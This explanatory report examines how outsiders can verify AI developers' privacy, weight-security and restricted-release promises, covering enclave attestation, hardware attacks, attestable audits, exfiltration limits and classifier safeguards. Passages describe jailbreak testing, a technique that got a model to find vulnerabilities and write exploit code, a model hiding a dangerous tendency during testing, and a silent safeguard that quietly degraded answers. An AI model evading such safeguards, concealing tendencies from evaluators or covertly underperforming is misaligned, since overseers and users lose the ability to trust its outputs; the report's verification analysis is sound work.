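Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, makes similar promises for Gemini models running on Google's own chips, but outsiders could check less at launch. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a public ledger lists the hashes of the server applications. A hash identifies a build without revealing what the build does, and Google left wider inspection of the code for later. Google's internal systems check the servers' attestations against Google's own reference values and give a secret key to the servers that pass.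 The phone confirms that a server can use this key, but relies on Google to have checked the server properly. Google said it would later let outside experts inspect the evidence.

Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review the design and selected components of Private AI Compute, which took 100 person-days. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports several flaws, including a timing weakness that might identify users under particular conditions, though the reviewers rated it hard to exploit. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that provides the enclaves.

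Meta's Private Processing handles WhatsApp messages sent to Meta's AI models. When Meta announced the design in April 2025, it said phones would compare the servers' measurements with a ledger kept by a third party. The Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, Cohere plans to release the full serving software so that auditors can confirm the software does not log or leak data. Until Cohere releases it, customers can use an attestation to check which build is running but not how the build behaves.

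OpenAI's and Anthropic's data terms don't provide an attestation that customers can compare with published code. A forum post from late 2025, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, estimated a chance of about 70% that both companies would launch private clouds by mid-2027.

These services are also beginning to store data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) introduced a persistent memory layer that works across a user's devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, described it as still planned. Researchers can treat any code that saves data as a fault if a service is supposed to keep nothing, but a service with memory saves data on purpose, so they have to establish who can obtain the keys to that data.

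### Attacks by someone who can open the server

All these designs depend on the chip protecting the secrets stored in it, and in 2025 several groups of researchers showed that a person with access to the hardware could get around that protection. BadRAM, an attack that De Meulemeester and colleagues presented in May 2025, defeated the attestation of AMD's protected virtual machines, so a customer could receive a clean report from a machine that an attacker had altered. The attacker needed brief access to the server's memory modules and about $10 of equipment. AMD responded with firmware updates.

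That autumn some of the same researchers published Battering RAM, an attack using a device that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and its memory. It exposed protected data on Intel servers and bypassed AMD's fix for BadRAM. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue then published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. On Intel servers they extracted the secret keys that sign attestations, which let an attacker attest that approved software is running in an enclave when there is no enclave. On AMD servers they extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine, not the processor's own attestation key. They also used stolen attestation keys to undermine the assurances of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which work together with a protected processor.

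Intel and AMD responded to the autumn attacks by saying that their products are not designed to resist this kind of physical tampering. That is a reasonable position for a chip maker whose customers mostly worry about hackers and other tenants on the same machine, but it is much less help to customers who worry about the company that owns the machine.

Security specialists disagree about how valuable the technology is in its current state. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI noted the technology's vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications but still considered it a significant extra layer of defence. A practitioner writing on the blog Unmitigated Risk complained in April 2026 that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation does not work at scale, but still believes in it and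 cites PCC as a good example of its use.

### Why the owner is the awkward adversary

The owner of a data centre hires the guards and technicians, and can open the servers at any time, for as long as it likes, with nobody watching. If it also writes the software or designs the chips, it controls most of what the attestation is supposed to verify.

This may not matter much to an ordinary cloud customer. In the 2025 blog post *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze, a practitioner, argues that a cloud company has no business reason to attack its own customers, and that the technology's real use is to stop the company from complying with secret demands for their data. But someone checking an AI developer's promise wants to know whether the developer is keeping that promise, and the developer often owns or controls the machines.

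In their review of Google's service, Anderson and colleagues found strong protection against a rogue administrator, but concluded that Google could still expose user data if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, it could authorise a modified server that sends copies of the data elsewhere. They considered some power of this kind unavoidable, because the hardware that runs a model must have access to the data, and whoever designs that hardware can build in a way to extract it.

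The same applies to Apple, which designs PCC's original chips, signs the server software and writes the phone software that makes the checks. Apple photographs server components at high resolution during manufacture, and an independent observer monitors the checks Apple makes before putting servers into use. These measures would make large-scale tampering harder to hide, but they would not reveal a back door in the chip's design. Baker and colleagues list a possible remedy among their open research problems: scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design.

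Dividing control between companies is more practical today. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple approves the software, Google owns the buildings, and neither makes the main processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a ledger that can only grow records every Google machine in the fleet, and attesting sensitive components depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies also built an open-source version of the software underneath the protected machines.

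A thief who extracted one vendor's key would still lack the other's. Google is better placed than a thief because it makes one of the security chips, Titan, and has physical access to the rest. But it would have to deceive Apple as well as the public, and Apple has its own reputation to protect. Apple introduced these protections gradually during a preview over the summer, so the first users did not have all of them.

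### Running a secret test on a secret model

Enclaves can also protect an audit. A developer does not want to give an auditor its weights, and an auditor does not want to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets to an enclave that neither controls:

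1. The enclave starts from a public software image and produces an attestation containing a new public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer encrypts the model to the key, and the auditor encrypts the test.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only an overall score.
4. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes this in a transparency log.

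A second enclave can then serve the model to the public. It loads the weights only if their hash matches that of the audited weights, and it attaches a signed statement to each answer. Users would know they were getting the model the auditor tested, which outside testers cannot otherwise establish.

The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave, using ordinary processors because that type of enclave could not use a GPU. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, against 202 on a GPU. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches its run on ordinary processors without an enclave. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that support confidential computing.

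They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, while the uncompressed model on the GPU answered 58.9%. Compression accounts for part of the difference. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the copy's score only approximates the original's. Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the security hardware and the data centre. The parties could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware so that no single vendor could fake the result, but the weights could leak from each additional enclave.

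Even an attested score is only as informative as the test that produced it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that if a model hides a dangerous tendency during testing, its answers look the same as those of a model without the tendency. An enclave can prove that the model gave those answers, but not whether it has the tendency.

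### Spot checks on work done outside the enclave

Large models do not fit in most enclaves, and training needs even more memory than answering questions. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid the problem by using the enclave only for spot checks. Their system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see.

AFTUNE applies the replay idea from the previous section to smaller pieces of the training run, and uses an enclave instead of a trusted data centre. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. After training, an enclave at the provider's site recomputes the blocks the customer picks, so the weights stay secret.

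Recording the blocks added 11% to 36% to training time for language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. If a provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checked 10 would catch it about 65% of the time. Large frauds are easier to find. Checking 5% of the blocks would give a customer a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. But checking 30% would give only about a 50% chance of catching one that altered a fifth of the model's parameters at a single step.

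The method can also show that the provider used the agreed model, and not a cheaper one, for an individual answer. However, the researchers tested a 16-bit number format, and its rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate changes. They recommend 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory.

AFTUNE does not keep the customer's data private. The main computation runs outside the enclave, where the provider can copy everything. A customer can verify that the provider did the work it was paid for, but not that the provider did nothing else with the data.

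Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer would publish a hash commitment to its weights and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it from the customer's prompt, without revealing the weights. Physically opening the server would not help anyone forge a proof. Generating the proofs still takes far too much computation for everyday use. Jin and colleagues cite systems that need thousands of times the normal computation, and up to 15 minutes for one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer one token at a time would take about three days. The proofs also would not stop whoever runs the model from copying prompts, because they still see them. Computing on encrypted data would prevent that, but it is even less practical for AI models.

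### Three claims and their grades

For PCC, the claim "this software ran" is in grade 1 if the attestation is accurate, since anyone can compare what a server attests with the public log. The attestation's accuracy depends on the hardware, and outsiders have no routine way to check that the owner has not tampered with that hardware.

The claim that the software is harmless is harder to verify. Researchers can confirm that a PCC build has no remote shell, but if they find no other problem, they may have missed one. Bounties encourage more people to look, but the general claim remains in grade 3.

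The claim that no copy was kept depends on the right software, no hidden flaw in that software, and trustworthy hardware, so it gets the same grade as the weakest of the three. Apple's Private Cloud Compute provides good evidence that no individual employee kept a copy, but much less evidence that Apple as a company didn't.

| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
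| The server's attestation matches publicly logged software | 1 for PCC; 2 for Google's service | 1 for both, if Google opens its attestation evidence and code |
| Nobody has tampered with the hardware or taken its keys | 3 | 2, with inspections and chips that outsiders can compare with their designs |
| The published software has no remote shell or general-purpose logging | 1 for PCC | 1 |
| The software is harmless | 3 | 3 |
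| No copy was kept | 3 | 3; hardware checks would narrow the ways to hide one |
| A named model got a stated score on a secret test | 2 | 1, with attested audits in a public log |
| The provider fine-tuned the model as agreed | 2 | 2, with spot checks that are harder to fake |

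## The promise to keep model weights secure

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A thief with a copy escapes these controls and pays only for the computing power to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

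The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". They agreed to limit access to model weights, keep them somewhere "appropriately secure", and set up a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak the weights. The programme was to match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

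This is mostly a promise to make an effort, so a company could keep it by investing heavily in security and still have its weights stolen, or neglect security for years without being attacked. The promise also covers only "unreleased" weights. Most frontier developers sell access to models that customers can use but not download, and the text does not make clear whether the weights of those models count as unreleased.

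### What the signatories disclosed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concern weight security: cybersecurity for the weights, an insider-threat programme, and access limited to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

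Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three possible points, and Amazon and Google each earned one. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, because its table credits Palantir with all three points. The 17% average matches the text, which lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero.

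The reported average across all eight commitments also varies, from 52% on the conference's web page to 54% in the published paper's abstract. The paper's results section gives 53.3%, which matches the 256 points in the table. Without Palantir's three doubtful points it would be 52.7%, so 53% is the best figure either way.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding poor security. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Salesforce, for instance, sells insider-threat detection but scored zero on that indicator because it had published nothing showing that it uses such detection to protect its own AI systems. Some companies also had little to protect. Stability AI releases model weights openly, and the researchers doubt that the commitment suits companies that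 mostly do not build models.

The points that companies did earn are weak evidence of security too. Anthropic received a point because its security standard mentions an insider-risk programme, but nobody tested whether the programme works. Because the scores depend on what companies publish, a company with poor security could outscore a more secure one that publishes nothing.

### Five levels of attacker

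A promise to keep model weights secure means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords and bribed staff to armed break-ins. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

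| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
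| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

RAND offers these lists as guidance, not as a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but much less about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. So even if an auditor confirmed that a developer has every level 4 measure, experts could still disagree about whether the developer is safe from level 4 attackers.

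In 2024 RAND thought developers could not yet achieve level 5, and expected them to need help from national security agencies to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, begins to set out requirements for data centres to meet that level.

### What developers say they meet

Anthropic's security promises come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's ASL-3 standard, although it had not yet determined that the model needed that level of protection. The security part of ASL-3 aims to protect weights from sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and allowing only approved software to run on employees' computers.

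Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month. An earlier version of the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, defined in the policy as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard still covered employees without such access, but no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's level 3, by contrast, covers insiders generally. Anthropic recorded the amendment publicly, but a customer who knew only that ASL-3 was in force would not have known that it excluded these insiders.

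The footnote became important in a dispute on the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, in which it promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran Anthropic's models in their own data centres, and he argued that a team at one of these companies could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines with an executive's approval.

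Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 applied in every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. A colleague argued that the policy did not cover this threat, because people at a partner company with authorised access also count as insiders. Habryka took this to mean that the excluded group would number 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

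Outsiders can read the policy and interpret the word "insider", but only Anthropic and its partners know what would happen if a data-centre technician tried to copy the weights. Clinton gave some of his answer off the record.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the new policy recommends that companies across the industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's security level 4. A recommendation to the industry is a weaker promise than a requirement Anthropic sets for itself.

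In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now. It hopes and expects that these will leave it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

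Google DeepMind and OpenAI have set out their security requirements in similar frameworks. In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended specific RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead used the company's own security standard for models it rated "High" in capability. These frameworks show what the developers think they should do, but a verifier still needs evidence that they have done it.

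### A speed limit on outgoing data

One ASL-3 control takes advantage of the size of the weights. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold them and looks for unusual traffic. It has not published the limit, but an invented example shows how the control works. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second. Copying them would take

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

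If security staff stopped the thief after one day, the thief would have about 86 gigabytes, or 4% of the file. The same limit on outgoing data would still allow roughly 250,000 tokens of answers per second, because text takes up so little space.

A thief could cut the 23 days to about six by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, or to just over two by using ten outgoing connections, each with its own limit. The developer also needs a faster route for copying complete weights between data centres, and a thief may try to use it. Someone who steals a storage drive doesn't need the network at all.

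Anthropic said in 2025 that its limits on how fast data can leave its systems were preliminary, and that it expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this kind of control. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

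A customer cannot detect the limit, because the speed at which answers arrive depends on many other things. If Anthropic published a figure, outsiders would still have only its word that the limit was in force. An auditor with access could find out more:

1. Read the settings on the network equipment and compare them with the stated limit.
2. List every route by which data can leave, including those exempt from the limit.
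3. Create a dummy file of random numbers as large as the weights and try to send it out.
4. Record how much gets out before an alarm sounds, and whether anyone responds.
5. Return without notice, since an engineer can change a setting in minutes.

The hardest step is listing the routes, because the auditor has to know that the list is complete. A forgotten backup or an old copy on a research server could make the limit irrelevant. RAND includes less secure extra copies among its 38 ways to steal weights, and its level 4 measures include attempts to extract the weights.

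### Tests, audits, bounties and breaches

Sending out a dummy file is a small penetration test, in which people with permission to attack a system try to break in. If the testers get in, they can show exactly how, which is strong evidence of a weakness. If they fail, the strength of the evidence depends on how skilled they were and what they were free to try. A developer could say it passed a penetration test after any of the reviews RAND describes, so that statement alone doesn't show how demanding the test was. RAND asks for outside reviews at level 2. At level 3 it wants an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the designs and code, and permission to act as an insider. At level 4 the testers also need experience with intelligence agencies.

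Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it planned to hire a range of outside testers to simulate insider attacks. If it published who the testers were, how long they had and what they were not allowed to try, outsiders could judge the results better, even without the technical findings.

An audit can cover what a break-in attempt would miss, such as whether former employees kept their access or whether managers approved exceptions to the rules. It can also track whether a control keeps working over months. But the auditor has to examine the systems that hold the weights. A SOC 2 certificate doesn't have to cover weights specifically, and an auditor could examine a company's office accounts and customer database in detail without learning who can copy a model.

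Bug bounties are easier to check from outside, since a company has to advertise the reward. Yet Wang and colleagues found that companies scored an average of only 34.4% on the commitment that covers them, and eight scored zero. Bounties mostly attract people who attack systems they can reach over the internet, and an outsider cannot lawfully test whether a bribed engineer could steal the weights. The ASL-3 bounty that Anthropic described in May 2025 paid researchers to get past filters against weapons-related answers, which is a different problem from stealing weights.

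A government red team, in which officials play the attacker, would be the most realistic test of defenses against attacks by states, since intelligence agencies know techniques that private testers may never have seen. The government would probably keep the results secret, though, so the public would have to trust its summary. An intelligence agency might also prefer not to disclose a technique it uses itself.

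Outsiders can learn of some breaches without the developer's cooperation, but few have come to light. In 2024, RAND identified one permanent leak of a leading model, or two on a broader count, citing a Meta language model that leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model that leaked in early 2024. The public learned of both leaks because the models appeared online. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that US law treat the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. A duty to report such incidents would help outsiders only if the developer had noticed the theft.

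### Keeping defences secret

Developers have a good reason not to publish every detail of their security. A thief who knew the exact limit on outbound data could keep transfers just below it and avoid setting off an alarm. Some defences work only if they are secret. Anthropic's plans in 2024 included fake model weights, which would reveal an intruder who tried to open them but would be useless if the intruder knew which files were fake.

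Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security, but note that at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators for weights. Others could presumably do the same with little risk. A company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without saying what it looks for, and attackers would probably assume that a large AI company had one anyway.

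The details are harder to verify. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its board, all full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check whether Anthropic completes a "strong majority" of its security improvements. But since the company already shares the document with all full-time employees, showing it to a few carefully chosen auditors would add little to the risk of a leak.

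This is an argument for confidential audits, in which the auditor examines the settings, floor plans and test results but publishes only the conclusions. To be useful, the published verdict has to name the standard, the sites and dates covered, the kinds of attacker considered, and anything the company refused to show. A verdict that "the company meets ASL-3" would not have settled Habryka's dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what ASL-3 covers. The verdict could instead have addressed the dispute by stating that the company's controls would prevent staff at its cloud providers from copying the weights, without revealing how those controls work.

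Confidential audits only partly resolve the conflict. The auditor's files would describe the developer's weaknesses, so the auditor needs strong security too. Readers also have to trust that the published verdict reflects the confidential findings. With the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, readers would at least know how deeply the auditor had investigated.

Anthropic's current policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request such a review. The first Risk Report's table of contents lists a section on notable security controls. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August edition for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but only on the assumption that the company had not silently left out the worst. A reviewer with access to the full material could test that assumption.

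### When nobody notices a theft

Someone who steals model weights copies them, so the developer still has the original and its service continues as before. If the thief runs the model privately, outsiders have nothing to find. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

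A year without a reported theft is therefore weak evidence of security. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals a developer's weights in a given year, and the developer would detect and announce 30% of thefts. After a year with no announcement, the chance that a theft took place is

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 7%.

The absence of any announced theft lowers the estimated chance that the weights have been stolen only from 10% to 7%. If the developer would detect and announce 90% of thefts, it would lower the estimate to about 1%. Outsiders can't tell which case applies unless someone has tested the alarms, for example with a dummy file.

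The developer's incentives make this worse. A company that improves its monitoring may detect a theft its rivals would have missed, and if it reports the theft, it will look less secure than they do. A developer with poor monitoring can sincerely say that it knows of no theft, and it will appear to have kept its promise.

### Grading the security claims

Auditors with access can check particular controls, so claims about those controls belong in grade 2. The claim that the defences as a whole would stop a given class of attacker belongs in grade 3, because testers who fail to break in may have overlooked a weakness. The claim that nobody has stolen the weights also belongs in grade 3 if a thief would publish or sell them. It falls to grade 4 if the thief is a state that keeps its copy secret, because evidence may appear only years later or never.

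| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has published a standard for weight security | 1 | 1 |
| Only staff whose jobs require it have authorised access | 2 | 2 |
| An insider-threat programme exists and operates | 2 | 2 |
| A limit on outgoing data works on a named route | 2 | 2, with hardware limits that are harder to switch off |
| No unprotected copy or route exists | 3 | 3 |
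| A named team of testers failed to extract the weights | 2 | 2 |
| The defences would stop sophisticated criminals | 3 | 3, with better evidence from repeated tests |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | 3; 4 if a state keeps its copy secret | 3; 4 if a state keeps its copy secret |

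## Restricted releases and limits on military use

A developer that keeps its weights secure can still decide who may use the model and for what. In 2026 Anthropic set two much-discussed limits of this kind. It offered its Mythos models only to customers it had vetted, and it refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders can test parts of the first limit from an ordinary account, but very few people can check the second because it has to be upheld on classified networks.

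### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company did not offer it to the public. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations, many in power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

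A week later Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both forms, barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

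Mythos 5.1 followed in September, at first only for US organisations. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version.

Anthropic describes eligibility inconsistently. *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the model to "vetted organizations", but the rules in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also admit individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Finding an individual with access would therefore contradict the first description without showing that Anthropic had broken its rules.

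### What customers have to show

The cyber programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. A separate programme covers the life sciences.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
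| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must provide evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, and Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. For Defense Access, it aims to decide within two days.

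Anthropic can enforce some conditions through its own software. Its console counts approved users in the upper two tiers, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is within the limit again. For other conditions, Anthropic relies on the customer's word. A red team's employer has to attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance.

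By default, customers may use the programme only on their own code and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate approval, which usually requires that clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. If the firm tested a client's server without that approval, its prompts might look the same as prompts about its own server. Anthropic would have to ask who owned the server and either trust the answer or verify it.

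Vetting also cannot stop people who get access without applying. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, helped by a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The public learned of this from journalists, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

### Testing the public version

Anyone with an account can check that Fable has safeguards. If a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) detects a forbidden topic, a less capable Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch in June, the classifiers covered offensive cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model.

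A tester has to know which rules applied at the time of the test. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 let users search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had blocked, but still redirected requests for working exploits to Opus. A vulnerability search that showed a safeguard had failed in July could therefore be permitted use in October.

If a tester sends 300 randomly chosen forbidden requests and Fable blocks them all, probably fewer than 1% of such requests would get through. But an attacker does not choose at random, and can try thousands of wordings until one works. Before launch, Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

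Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to the export controls. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same, and that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both sides could be right, since a safeguard can stop nearly all dangerous requests and still let a few borderline ones through.

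Testers can easily miss a safeguard that gives no notice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction that made its help less effective for some work on building frontier AI models and gave users no notice when it applied. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and might have taken the poor answer for an ordinary mistake. People knew about the restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. After complaints, the company replaced it with a visible switch to an Opus model and recorded the change in the card on 11 June.

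### Comparing two services statistically

A single poor answer proves little, so a tester can compare many answers from two services. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this by treating each service as a probability distribution over answers and testing whether the two distributions are the same.

The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a reference copy of the model and to the service under test. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, two honest copies will often give different answers. The tester therefore needs a measure of similarity between answers, called a kernel. A simple one counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The test statistic is then

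average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between them.

Suppose two reference answers match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 50%. The statistic is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20, and it should be close to zero if both are the same model. To check whether 0.20 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 0.20 or more, the tester concludes that the two differ.

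With that threshold, an honest provider fails about one test in 20, or two or three a year if the tester runs it every week. How often the test misses a real change depends on the size of the change and the number of answers the tester collects. The researchers tried the test on models they had altered in known ways, such as by compressing or fine-tuning them. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected the median alteration 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released. A difference does not prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed a model to save money or made a mistake in its settings.

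Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copy. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can do this for Fable. An outsider could still compare Fable's answers in November and December, or on two cloud platforms. To check that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model, they would need a vetted customer to provide Mythos's answers. The two models' answers should match on harmless prompts but not on cybersecurity prompts, because Opus would write some of Fable's. A match would show only that the two behave alike on the chosen prompts. Anthropic's published scores are consistent with a shared model. On a test of agentic scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards.

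### Private exceptions, monitoring and staff

Probing and statistical comparison cannot reveal whether Anthropic has turned off the safeguards for someone else. Both methods measure only the answers that the tester's own accounts receive, and an exception for another customer would not change those answers. The shared model also makes exceptions easy to create, because Anthropic can change the safeguards on an account without training a new model.

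The published rules allow some exceptions. An archived copy of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company may sign contracts that tailor its use restrictions for certain government customers. An auditor could compare the list of accounts with lifted safeguards against the list of approved customers. This would rule out a private exception only if the auditor knew that the first list included every such account and every internal route to the model.

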